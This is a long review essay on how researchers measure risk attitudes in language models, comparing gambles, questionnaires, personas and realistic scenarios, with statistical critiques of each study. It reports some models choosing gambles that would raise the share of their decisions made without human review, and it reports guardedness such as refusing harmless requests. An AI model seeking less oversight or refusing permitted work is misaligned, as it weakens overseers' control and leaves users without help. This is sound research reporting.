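All five models in the table were most cautious when choosing for a human, but Llama's result is weaker evidence of caution than the others. We would expect a score of 10.44 from a risk-neutral model that usually gambles when the options are tied, and 9.58 from one that usually takes the sure amount. Llama may have changed only how it broke ties at 10 tokens, which would not reduce the human's expected payoff. By contrast, Kimi, Opus and GLM gave up expected value when they chose for a human.

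People are usually risk averse, so a model choosing to suit a human client should be more cautious than it would be for itself, and its caution need not reflect its own risk attitude. If these models were choosing this way, they underestimated how cautious people are. Kimi's and Opus's scores for a human client correspond to a g of about 0.25. Holt and Laury's subjects centred on about 0.3 to 0.5, which would make the token gamble worth between 5 and 7.4 tokens.

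The researchers interpret the other four models' indifference as a strong commitment to expected value. Those models might also have assumed that a human would want the most tokens on average, which is reasonable when the prompt doesn't say what a token is worth.

### What the tokens buy

In the last experiment, the tokens had a use. For the model itself or another AI, more tokens meant either more GPU cores (processors for running AI) or stronger steering of its future answers towards helpful and aligned behavior. For a human, each token was worth $10. The prompts gave no exchange rate for cores or steering.

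Adding a consequence to the plain token gamble reliably changed models' choices in 20 of 42 usable comparisons, and in 18 of those the models became more cautious, moving towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any consequence. Opus 5 shifted by 0.5 to 1.2 tokens in response to both cores and steering, but didn't respond to money for a human. Gemini became 0.67 tokens more cautious when a human would receive money, but didn't respond to the other consequences. Wherever cores and steering had clearly different effects, steering produced more caution.

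It is hard to say how much of this reflects an attitude to risk, because each extra GPU core may be less useful than the last. It is even less clear that a model should want as much steering as possible. The money condition is easier to interpret, since few people would find the second $100 much less useful than the first.

For Opus 5, the shifts were also about as large as those caused by rewording the question. Attaching a consequence adds text to the prompt, so the change in wording could explain some of the effect. But all four of Opus 5's reliable shifts were towards caution, and random sensitivity to wording would probably have produced a more mixed result. Gemini's shift is more clearly a response to the money, because rewording hardly changed its answers.

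Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that the effects of beneficiary and money add up, but their comparison doesn't show that the two effects are independent. Gemini became 0.39 tokens more cautious when the beneficiary changed from itself to a human, and another 0.67 when the human's tokens became money, for a total of 1.06. Any two successive changes add up to the total change in this way. To test independence, the researchers would also need to measure how a model responds to money for itself, which they didn't do. Their other results suggest that beneficiary and consequence can interact. Sonnet 5 treated itself and another AI alike when the tokens had no use, but it was more cautious for the other AI when they bought GPU cores or steering. Opus 5 did the reverse, treating the two differently when the tokens had no use and alike when they bought GPU cores.

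### Even odds and imaginary prizes

No model received a reward in these experiments, so the consequence experiment measures how models respond to a description of a reward. They might respond differently to a reward they had reason to expect. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) leaves open whether a language model experiences such a task as hypothetical or real.

Every gamble also had even odds, so the experiments did not test the small probabilities that often matter in insurance and safety. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, and a model might do the same. A model that treated a 1% chance as if it were 5%, but treated 50% correctly, would score as neutral in all the experiments above. Yet it would pay up to $500 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $10,000, which is an average loss of only $100.

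## Giving the same models lotteries, risk games and questionnaires

The experiments with a single gamble changed its wording, its stakes and who would benefit. Even if a model passed all of those tests, we wouldn't know how it plays a card game or divides a portfolio. Researchers have therefore given the same models several different tasks, as Pedroni, Frey and their colleagues did with people in Basel and Berlin.

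### Fifty models and five tasks

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) put five tasks to 50 models, 100 times each. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and range from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview to open models with fewer than a billion parameters. The tasks were:

- a self-description, in which the model calls itself risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse
- a self-rating of its willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10, much like the question in the German survey
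- an investment game, in which it has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet
- a menu of six options with even odds, from a certain 28 to a gamble between 2 and 70
- a portfolio to divide between a stock fund (an average return of 9.08% a year, with a standard deviation of 17.93%) and Treasury bonds (4.25% and 1.98%)

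Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a "remarkably stable" risk persona. In one test, they multiplied the sums in the three choice tasks by 10 and by 100, and checked whether the models kept their places in the ranking from cautious to bold. In the portfolio task, the original ranking explained 73% of the variation in the ranking at 10 times the stakes and 95% at 100 times. The figures were 46% and 51% for the investment game, and 64% and 45% for the menu. This is fair evidence of rank-order stability, but only within each task.

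They also tested whether a model's self-description predicted its answers in the other four tasks. On the portfolio task's scale of 0 to 10, a model that always called itself risk-averse put about 1.6 points less into stocks than one that always called itself neutral. In each choice task, however, only one of the two non-neutral self-descriptions predicted a difference from neutral models. In the investment game, self-described risk-lovers bet more than neutral models, but self-described risk-averse models did not bet less. In the menu and portfolio tasks, risk-averse models took less risk than neutral ones, but risk-lovers did not take more.

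Neither of these tests compares one choice task with another, but the paper lists every model's average score in each task. The correlations below, across the 50 models, are hand-calculated from those averages and don't appear in the paper.

| | Menu | Portfolio | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment game | −0.06 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Menu | | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Portfolio | | | 0.23 |

With 50 independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and only one of the six does. The three correlations between choice tasks average 0.16, compared with 0.08 for people in Basel and Berlin and 0.20 for people in the large meta-analysis. Models' choices therefore seem to agree across tasks about as weakly as people's do.

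Noise is a poor explanation for the disagreement between tasks in these models, though it could explain much of it in people. A typical model's bets in the investment game varied by about $2 between answers, so its average over 100 answers has a standard error of about 20 cents. The models' averages differed from each other by ten times that, which implies a reliability of about 0.99. The wording of each task never changed, so it could still have distorted the scores. If we instead use the agreement between stakes as a rough measure of reliability, correcting for it raises the highest correlation from 0.31 to only 0.39.

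The models' levels of caution don't match across tasks either. Under constant relative risk aversion, anyone who bets more than about $1.30 of the $10 has a g below 0.5 and should therefore choose one of the two riskiest options on the menu. The average bet was above that amount for 46 of the 50 models, but only seven of them averaged the fifth option or higher on the menu.

Some results are hard to interpret as any kind of risk attitude. RakutenAI-7B bet $1 of its $10 every time, but always put 8 points out of 10 into stocks. Zephyr-7B called itself risk-averse in 99% of its answers, yet rated its willingness to take risks at 8.11, the highest of all 50 models. In the investment game, o1-preview bet $4.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $4.85. Its bets could only vary that much if nearly all of them were close to either $0 or $10, so almost none were near the average.

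Many of the smaller models may simply have misunderstood the task. Yi-6B's bets had a standard deviation of $6.46, which is possible only if some of them were for more money than it had. The investment game is also slightly ambiguous about whether the payout of "two and a half times" the bet includes the stake. A dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average if it does and gains 15.5 cents if it doesn't. Two models that interpreted the payout differently would bet different amounts even if they had the same attitude to risk.

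Current models may be more consistent across tasks. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) finds that open models have more consistent patterns of risk tolerance after the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A model that maximises expected value everywhere would bet all $10, choose one of the last two options on the menu and put everything into stocks. None of the 50 models came close to doing all three, but the newer models that were risk-neutral in the token gamble might.

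### Training that moves some tasks and not others

Ouyang and colleagues mainly wanted to know how safety training affects risk-taking. They trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on up to 178 example conversations that showed harmless, helpful or honest behavior, then repeated the tasks.

| Version | Self-rating (0–10) | Bet (of $10) | Menu (1–6) | Stocks (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
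| Harmless | 6.27 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 7.02 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 6.03 | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

The version trained on all three sets took less risk in every task. Across five models, the researchers estimate that a 10% improvement in ethics scores lowers risk-taking by 2% to 8%. But the narrower training had mixed effects. All four trained versions called themselves risk-averse all 100 times, yet the helpful version rated itself more willing to take risks than the original did and bought more stocks. It became more cautious only in the investment game and on the menu.

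Even the menu results may reflect a habit of answering "B" rather than caution. A score of exactly 2.00 means that the model chose option B every time. The helpful, honest and fully trained versions still chose B every time, or nearly so, when the prompt told them to be risk-loving.

The fully trained version also changed its self-ratings more than its choices when given such instructions. It rated its willingness to take risks at 6.22 when told to be risk-loving and 4.08 when told to be risk-averse, but it bet nothing in either case.

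### Choosing as someone else

Another way to test consistency is to assign a model a character and check whether the character's risk attitude stays the same when the task changes. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, did this with two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They used 400 short biographies written by another model, half of men and half of women, aged 20 to 60. One described a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who hikes in the desert and is interested in day trading.

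The models first classified each person's attitude to risk as an investor. Llama labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse but 24.5% of the men. Next, the models took on each person's role and divided $10 between an S&P 500 fund and Treasury notes. Llama put an average of $6.33 into stocks when playing men and $5.11 when playing women. Both models also portrayed older people as more cautious in both tasks.

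In the third study, each character had to compare gambles with a list of sure amounts. From the answers, Liu and colleagues estimated prospect theory's value function:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and −λ(−x)^β for losses

An α above 1 makes a person more willing to take risks for gains, and λ measures loss aversion. This time the male and female characters hardly differed. Llama's α was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women, and its λ was 0.52 for men and 0.49 for women. OLMo's α and λ were close to 1 for both sexes.

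Liu and colleagues suggest that the models can't apply a person's characteristics in such a complex decision. A simpler explanation for OLMo's results is that it may have compared the expected values stated in the prompt and ignored the biography. Its α, β and λ were all near 1, and a chooser with those values who weights outcomes by their stated probabilities maximises expected value.

The list of sure amounts was also too coarse to show moderate differences. One gamble paid $200 with a 30% chance and $100 otherwise, for an expected value of $130. The nearest sure amounts were $125.99 and $141.42. If nobody distorts the odds, everyone with an α between about 0.44 and 2.45 switches between those two amounts, whether they are fairly cautious or love risk. The study combined several gambles, and those with a wider spread separate people better, but it could still have missed some real differences.

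The first two studies agree mostly at the level of groups, and the models may have applied the same stereotypes about women and older people in both. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the characters a model called risk-averse were also the ones who bought the fewest stocks. None of this measures the model's own attitude, but it matters for a model that advises clients, because the model could describe a cautious client correctly and then ignore her caution when choosing gambles for her.

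### Repeatable answers to a questionnaire

Questionnaires are much cheaper to run than games, and researchers gave them to models early on. *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used an older 50-item version of DOSPERT with answers from 1 to 5, and converted the totals to a scale from 20 (most cautious) to 100 (boldest). Six models answered the whole questionnaire five times, and each model's totals varied little, with standard deviations of 0.36 to 2.23 points. Among the 12 models tested, the totals ranged from 38.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61.2 for Llama 3.2 3B.

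Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that models have fairly stable "risk personalities". They showed that the questionnaire scores are repeatable and differ between models, but they did not compare the scores with choices in any task. We therefore don't know whether a high score predicts bold choices, and the models may just have learned to describe themselves as careful.

The pattern across domains fits that suspicion. All 12 models scored between 20 and 28 on ethics, where the items include shoplifting and cheating on exams, and five had the lowest possible score. They scored between 52 and 82 on recreation. Developers train models to reject dishonest behavior, and recreational risks such as skydiving aren't dishonest.

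We can also calculate correlations between domains from the published scores. Across the 12 models, the correlation is 0.83 between finance and health, but only 0.06 between finance and social risks. The first figure is far higher than any correlation in the choice tasks that Ouyang and colleagues used. But it is very uncertain with so few models, and much of it comes from two of the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, which score high in both domains.

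### Stated intentions and the card game

*The Personality Illusion* (Han et al., 2025) compared models' self-reports on Big Five personality questionnaires, which cover openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, with their behavior. The models' answers formed coherent profiles, but these profiles did not predict their choices in behavioral tasks. In the Columbia Card Task, the link between traits and risk-taking went in the direction expected from people about as often as chance would produce.

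This result leaves open whether the fault lies with the models or the questionnaire. Broad traits are weak predictors of specific acts in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Several of the same researchers therefore tried a questionnaire about the task itself. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. (Kocielnik's study of the internal workings of four small models is separate.)

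The questionnaire follows the theory of planned behavior, which holds that people's intentions predict their actions well when the question specifies the action and the setting. Where a Big Five item asks whether the model sees itself as "someone who is cautious", the new items ask, for example, whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

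Each model played the card game and answered two questionnaires, one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains, in each of 27 settings. The settings combined three temperatures with different random seeds and system prompts. Kocielnik and colleagues then calculated a separate correlation for each model across its roughly 54 runs and averaged over the models. They did the same for three other tasks, which measured how often a model gives in to someone who disagrees with it, how well it judges its own confidence, and how strongly it associates social groups with stereotypes. The prompts never told the models to act on their answers.

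| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Giving in to disagreement | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Judging its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Without the stereotype task, the average correlation between intention and behavior in a shared conversation was 0.40, which Kocielnik and colleagues describe as human-level. That description is too generous for risk-taking. The card game had the weakest correlation of the four tasks, at 0.22, so intentions explained about 5% of the variation in behavior. In separate conversations, the correlation was 0.12 and intentions explained between 1% and 2%, though the drop from 0.22 is within the margin of error.

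The Big Five did even worse. Even in a shared conversation, the best trait for each of the first three tasks had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neuroticism, which ought to make a player more careful in the card game, had a correlation of 0.02. So asking about the specific task does help, but not much for the card game.

### Correcting the card-game result for noise

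Kocielnik and colleagues also measured how well each model's answers in a shared conversation matched its answers under the same settings in separate ones. For the card game, the correlation was 0.23 for the stated intentions and 0.41 for the number of cards. If we treat these figures as reliabilities, the formula for noise gives

0.12 / √(0.23 × 0.41) ≈ 0.39

With measures this unreliable, even a perfect relationship between intention and behavior would show up as a correlation of only about 0.31, so the observed 0.12 could reflect a moderate relationship.

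I wouldn't put much weight on the 0.39, however. Both reliabilities are far below the 0.7 that Frey and colleagues require before they correct anything. If the margin of error on the 0.12 is about 0.08, as it was for the figure from shared conversations, the corrected value could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.65, even if the reliabilities are exact. A proper retest would also repeat the same conditions, but one run had the questionnaire and the game together and the other had them apart. Any effect of the questionnaire on the game lowers the agreement between the runs, and the formula treats that effect as noise.

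Another problem is that the test can detect a link between a model's intentions and its card-playing only if changing the temperature, seed or system prompt shifts the model's attitude. If that attitude were perfectly fixed, runs would differ only because of noise, and the correlation would be zero. Low correlations across runs of one model don't show whether models that describe themselves as bolder than others also turn over more cards. Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences between models in their self-reports do correlate with differences in their behavior, so they still consider the questionnaires useful for choosing between models.

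### How a questionnaire changes what comes after it

The fall in the other correlations is easier to explain. In a shared conversation, the model's input still contains the questionnaire and the model's answers when the task begins. A question about whether it intends to stand by its own judgment can then act as a mild instruction to do so, an effect psychologists call priming.

Answering a questionnaire first can strongly affect how a model behaves later in the same conversation, as the task about disagreement shows. In this task, the model answers a moral dilemma, sees someone give the opposite answer, and then answers again. Several models almost never changed their answers when the questionnaire came first, but changed them 75% to 100% of the time without it. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 nearly reversed their behavior between the two conditions, with correlations of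 about −0.9 or lower. An examiner who asked about independence and then tested it in one conversation would have found these models very independent, even though they would have been very compliant with users who never gave them the questionnaire.

Priming can also affect the self-report if a model agrees with whatever policy the questionnaire describes. Either way, the two measures match because both depend on the same text, and they stop matching when taken separately. By contrast, stereotyped associations were nearly identical in both conditions, with a correlation of 0.98, so the questionnaire changed them very little. Results for the card game fell between these extremes.

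Risk researchers should give a model the questionnaire and the game in separate conversations. They should also separate any two games, because a model may turn down a gamble to be consistent with an earlier refusal in the same conversation.

Assigning characters to the models did not make their self-reports match their behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 personas, which made the models' descriptions of themselves more varied and more repeatable. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stability of its stated intentions in the card game rose by 0.61. But the correlation between stated intentions and behavior in the game did not change reliably. Nine models' self-reports had failed to predict behavior in separate conversations, and none improved enough to reverse that result. Similarly, the models in Liu and colleagues' study described their assigned characters in clearly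 different ways but made almost the same choices in the gambles for each one.

### Does a cautious self-description identify a cautious model?

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models directly. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to all 25 models 30 times. A factor analysis of the direct questions found five dimensions. Two are close to risk-taking: guardedness (being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests) and boldness (being original, confident and opinionated).

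The models also replied to 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the same five dimensions. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated only 0.09 with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.10 for boldness and −0.14 for guardedness. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it far more guarded.

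Measurement noise can't explain the result on guardedness. The self-reports were very reliable, and the ratings of guardedness were reliable enough to allow an observed correlation of up to about 0.78. Human raters and a panel of AI models also agreed on which models were guarded, with a correlation of 0.63. So models differ visibly in how guarded they are, but their self-reports don't reflect this. Self-reports and ratings agreed somewhat only on verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, and even that was uncertain with 25 models.

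This seems to conflict with Kocielnik and colleagues' view that self-reports help in choosing between models, but the two studies asked different questions. Contreras used general descriptions and open-ended replies, whereas the card-game items were about the task that followed. Self-reports may distinguish models on a task that the questionnaire describes precisely, but not on anything broader. That would limit their use, because someone who can describe a task that precisely can usually run it.

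The format of the question mattered too. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct questions, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. A guarded model is not necessarily averse to gambles, because refusing to explain how a lock works and taking the sure 9 tokens could have quite different causes.

### General principles and particular choices

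Economists make a similar comparison between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models which of two principles they favored in general, using ten phrasings of each question. For investments, the principles were caution and expected value. They then gave the models concrete choices between two options, and compared how often the models favored each principle in the general questions and in the concrete choices.

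If a model endorses caution in 80% of the general questions but makes the cautious choice in only 30% of the scenarios, its deviation is 0.5. Over six items on risk, the average deviation was 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one item, GPT-4.1 reached the maximum of 1, meaning it always stated one principle and always chose by the other. In this study, too, the researchers asked the questions in separate chats, because models tended to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

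The smaller of these averages is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because deviations can't be negative and random variation therefore pushes their average up. A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would show an average deviation of about 0.18 if each percentage came from ten answers. Some deviations may also be sensible, since Gu and colleagues deliberately changed details such as the odds, and a cautious investor can accept a gamble when the odds are good enough. GPT-4.1's average is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but it could reflect inconsistency, reasonable responses to the details, or both.

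Choices don't always predict other choices either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit it. The paper then used the rankings in behavioral experiments and reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behavior. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models appeared to care more about others and the environment in dedicated preference tasks than in strategic games, where they favored their own payoff more strongly than predicted.

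More encouragingly, the second paper also found that preferences and decision-making habits estimated from one game generally predicted a model's choices in another game at least as well as the behavior the researchers had intended the model to show did. Neither paper is about risk, but if the same holds for gambles, a researcher who wants to predict how a model will invest should start from its choices in a similar investment task rather than from a questionnaire.

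### A full battery for models

None of these studies repeats with language models what Frey and colleagues did with 39 measures and 1,507 people. Ouyang and colleagues tested enough models for a first attempt, but they used only three choice tasks, each with one wording, and did not look for a common factor. Contreras did a factor analysis, but it covered self-descriptions and included nothing about gambles. Kocielnik and colleagues used only one risk task.

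A full battery would need several games, price lists and questionnaires, each given in several wordings and in separate conversations. It would also need a counterpart to the questions that ask people how often they smoke or gamble. This could be a record of the risks models take as agents, such as how often they delete files without backing them up.

The hardest part is finding enough independent models. If the true correlation between two tasks is about 0.16, as the averages from the 50 models suggest, a researcher needs roughly 300 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers can download thousands of open models, but most are variants of a few dozen originals. They can create more variation by giving one model many personas or training it in different ways, but they would then learn how risk-taking varies among versions of that model, which may differ from how it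 varies between Claude, Gemini and GPT.

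## From bare gambles to medical, investment and AI-safety decisions

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models treat realistic decisions the way they treat a bare gamble over tokens. They wrote thirteen scenarios with the same structure as the token gamble, a choice between a certain result and an even chance of a better or a worse one. In the first six scenarios below, the model decides for people. In the other seven, it is an AI system deciding about its own resources, performance or freedom.

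| Decision | Outcomes of the gamble | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for a brain disease | 15 or 2 more years of life | 8.5 | 76% |
| Teachers' pension fund | 12% or 2% a year | 7 | 71% |
| Crops in a drought | 7 or 1 tonnes per hectare | 4 | 75% |
| Subway extension | finished in 3 or 12 years | 7.5 | 60% |
| School curriculum | test score of 82 or 58 | 70 | 17% |
| Restoring an ecosystem | biodiversity index of 85 or 35 | 60 | 42% |
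| AI's processing speed | 200 or 30 teraflops | 115 | 74% |
| AI's user ratings | 88 or 45 out of 100 | 66.5 | 32% |
| AI's energy supply | 150 or 40 megawatt-hours a day | 95 | 58% |
| AI's dataset | 95% or 60% accuracy | 77.5 | 23% |
| AI's tools | 92% or 50% of tasks completed | 71 | 30% |
| AI's autonomy | 80 or 10 decisions in 100 without review | 45 | 78% |
| AI's reach | 50 or 2 million users | 26 | 92% |

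The spread is half the distance between the two outcomes, as a percentage of their average, and is the largest premium a sensible chooser could show. Mikaelson and colleagues first compared premiums directly and called a model strongly risk averse if it gave up more than 20% of the average result. Most models were close to neutral in nearly every scenario. Claude Opus 5 was strongly averse in six of the thirteen, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly averse only in the pension decision. But because the spreads are so small in the school curriculum and dataset scenarios, no model could have met this standard in the first and hardly any could have in the second.

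### Predicting a scenario from its numbers

A model might be more cautious about the pension than about the tokens simply because the numbers differ. To separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the story, Mikaelson and colleagues used four steps:

1. They offered each model plain coin flips in dollars, with no story and no beneficiary. The average payoff was $4, $20, $100 or $200 and the spread was 15%, 40%, 70% or 100%, which makes 16 gambles. Each gave a certainty equivalent on the scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.
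2. They fitted a surface to these 16 scores, where s is the spread and EV the expected value: score = c₀ + c₁s + c₂s² + c₃ log(EV) + c₄ s log(EV). They kept the third and fifth terms only where they improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.
3. They put each scenario's average and spread into the formula to predict the model's score from the numbers alone.
4. They subtracted the prediction from the actual score and treated the remainder as the effect of context. A scenario counted as having moved the model only if the remainder's confidence interval was more than half a step on the list of sure amounts away from zero.

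The treatment decision has an average of 8.5 years and a spread of 76%. Interpolating between Opus 5's published scores gives a predicted score of about 0.44, so the model should be indifferent between the gamble and a certain 7.8 years. If it instead accepted any certain gain above 5 years, its score would be (5 − 2)/13 = 0.23, and the effect of context would be 0.23 − 0.44 = −0.21.

The method assumes that a model would treat 8.5 years of life like $8.50 if the scenario had no effect on its choices. As a partial check, the researchers repeated some of the plain gambles in tokens. For six of the eight models with a usable surface, the unit made no difference. Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were closer to risk-neutral with tokens than with dollars, so part of the scenario's apparent effect on their results comes from the unit.

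### How well the bare gambles predicted

The 21 cells of the full battery were the thirteen scenarios and the token gamble's eight combinations of beneficiary and consequence. The middle column below gives the range of each model's scores at the four extremes of the plain dollar gambles.

| Model | Plain dollar gambles | Effect of context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | more cautious about the pension only |
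| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.48 | more cautious about the pension only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.45–0.46 | more cautious about the pension only |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.43–0.48 | none |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41–0.46 | more cautious in 9 of the 13 scenarios |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34–0.40 | varies by scenario |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.31–0.43 | bolder in 15 of the 21 cells |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.16–0.34 | closer to neutral in the token and AI cells |
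| Qwen3-8B | no usable surface | unknown |

Given the spacing of the offers, GPT-5.6 Sol's and Gemini's scores of 0.48 are effectively neutral.

For the first four models, choices on the plain gambles predicted choices in nearly every scenario. But for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, assuming that the model maximises expected value would have worked just as well, and for Llama it would have worked better. Llama scored within 0.05 of risk-neutral in 20 of the 21 cells, although it was clearly cautious about plain dollar gambles. According to its written reasoning, Llama guessed the decision maker's attitude to risk when the prompt named nobody, and its guess became more cautious as the sums grew. When a scenario supplied a person and a purpose, it stopped guessing and chose by expected value.

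The test is also fairly coarse. Opus 5 was reliably more cautious with a human's tokens than with its own, by about 1.1 tokens, but that is less than 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1. All eight of its token cells fell within 0.04 of the prediction, so they counted as unaffected by context.

Mikaelson and colleagues summarise each model in a profile with three parts: its average score over the battery, whether any domain pushes it from risk averse to risk seeking or back, and whether it switches to the sure option gradually or all at once. No model moved between risk averse and risk seeking. Even Opus 5, which they describe as highly sensitive to domain, was never clearly risk seeking, though the strength of its caution varied enormously. Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek switched gradually in several cells, and the others rarely or never did.

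The published tables don't give each model's score in each scenario, so we can't calculate whether the models that are more cautious about plain gambles are also more cautious in decisions about patients or pensions. We can do this for the token gamble. Across the eight models with a surface, the hand-calculated rank correlation between caution about an even chance of $400 or nothing and caution about the token gamble is −0.22 when the model chooses for itself and 0.25 when it chooses for a human. With a gamble of $8 or nothing, the correlations are −0.26 and 0.44. Eight models are too few to distinguish any of these correlations from zero or to rule out a strong relationship.

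### The teachers' pension fund

In the pension scenario, the model plays a senior fund manager responsible for public school teachers' retirement savings. One fund returns a fixed percentage every year for a decade, and the other has an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini both chose a guaranteed 5.5% over the gamble, which averages 7%. Nearly all the other stories had no effect on these two models' choices.

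The models' caution in the pension decision may partly reflect the size of the sums. The surface compares a 7% return with a $7 coin flip, whereas a pension fund holds many millions. In the stakes experiment, the same models became more cautious as plain gambles approached $10 million. Their scores there, converted to the scale from 0 to 1, were about 0.42 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.35 for Gemini. A model counts as strongly averse in the pension decision if it scores below 0.36. The amount of money could therefore explain most of Gemini's caution and perhaps half of GPT-5.6 Sol's, without assuming a special attitude to pensions.

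The pension scenario also differs from the treatment decision in who bears the risk. With the riskier drug, half the patients gain 15 years and half gain 2, so each patient faces a gamble, but an official who treats thousands of people knows the total almost exactly. With the pension fund, one outcome applies to everyone. Opus 5 gave this as a reason for caution, noting that good and bad luck can't average out in a one-off bet.

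Compounding makes it hard to decide what counts as neutral. Over ten years, a dollar grows to $3.11 at 12% and to $1.22 at 2%, for an average of $2.16. A guaranteed return of 8% produces the same amount. A manager who maximised the fund's expected final value would therefore demand a guaranteed return of at least 8%, and would score 0.6, which looks like risk seeking.

A manager who switches at 7% scores as neutral but is risk averse about final wealth. The implied g, the parameter for constant relative risk aversion, is exactly 0.9, which is "very risk averse" on Holt and Laury's scale. When g is 0.9, utility is proportional to the tenth root of final wealth. The tenth root of ten years' growth is one year's growth, so averaging utilities is the same as averaging annual returns. To score as strongly averse in this scenario, a manager has to switch below 5.6%, which requires a g above about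 2.2.

That is still less cautious than many people are about their pensions. The Dutch construction workers in the study by Goossens and colleagues had higher median values of g in both tasks that involved gambling with pension income. The comparison is rough, because managing a fund differs from making choices about one's own income, and confusion may have inflated the workers' values. But a model that stayed as risk-neutral about the pension as it was about tokens would probably serve such members worse than one that became more cautious.

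The models' explanations suggest that they use two conflicting rules. When offered a certain 5%, Gemini sometimes took it to protect retirees from the 2% outcome, and sometimes gambled on the grounds that pension funds typically plan on 6.5% to 7.5%, so a certain 5% would guarantee a shortfall. Both arguments make sense, and the scenario doesn't specify the return the fund needs. If the fund needs 4%, the certain option always meets the target and the gamble meets it half the time. If it needs 6%, the certain option never meets the target. Adding the required return to the prompt would show whether the models avoid shortfalls or avoid uncertain returns in general.

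Opus 5 also gave both answers at 5%, and the bold one contains a mistake. In the cautious answer, it correctly wrote that the certain fund is better with a g of about 5, which makes the gamble worth only 3.7% a year. In the bold answer, it wrote that the gamble is worth about 5.9% even with a g of 10. That figure is right for a single year's growth, but when a g of 10 is applied to the wealth that retirees have after ten years, the gamble is worth about 2.8%. If this calculation influenced the choice, the arithmetic error made the model look less risk averse.

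Models' training data also includes a great deal of investment advice, and Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that this scenario prompts models to apply it. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that models give conventional financial advice. It found that following GPT-5.2's recommendations to survey respondents would move people towards what economists' life-cycle theory prescribes, with more people holding diversified shares, a lower proportion of shares at older ages, and larger emergency savings. A model can learn to give such advice without having any attitude to risk of its own.

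### An AI's own autonomy

Context affected Opus 5 most in the scenario about autonomy, in which an AI system operates under one of two sets of rules. The first lets it make a fixed share of its decisions without human review. Under the second, there is a 50% chance that it can make 80% of its decisions without human review, and a 50% chance that errors in the rules trigger a safety review, which cuts the share to 10%.

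When the fixed share was 34, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the gamble's average, 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45, and took the gamble. Opus 5 kept the fixed share even when it was only 14. Context lowered Opus 5's score by 0.44, to nearly zero, so it accepted almost any certain amount above the worst outcome. In the scenario about reach, its score fell by 0.31, so an even chance of 50 million or 2 million users was worth roughly 7 to 9 million to it, while the average was 26 million.

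A certainty equivalent measures an attitude to risk only if the chooser wants more of whatever is on offer, so it would be a mistake to read these figures as extreme risk aversion. Opus 5 wrote, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake", and argued that human review catches errors it can't detect itself. It also treated the possible errors as evidence that the second set of rules was unreliable, even if the AI ended up with more freedom. On that view, the gamble is worse for reasons unrelated to the spread of its outcomes.

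A simple preference for as little autonomy as possible also doesn't explain Opus 5's choices. A model with that preference would choose the gamble, which averages 45, over a fixed share of 70. It would therefore choose the fixed share less often as that share rose, and the researchers excluded any cell with that pattern. They could test whether the uncertainty matters at all by narrowing the gamble's spread without changing the story. If Opus 5 still refused a gamble between 44 and 46 decisions when the fixed share was 30, the faulty rules would explain its refusal.
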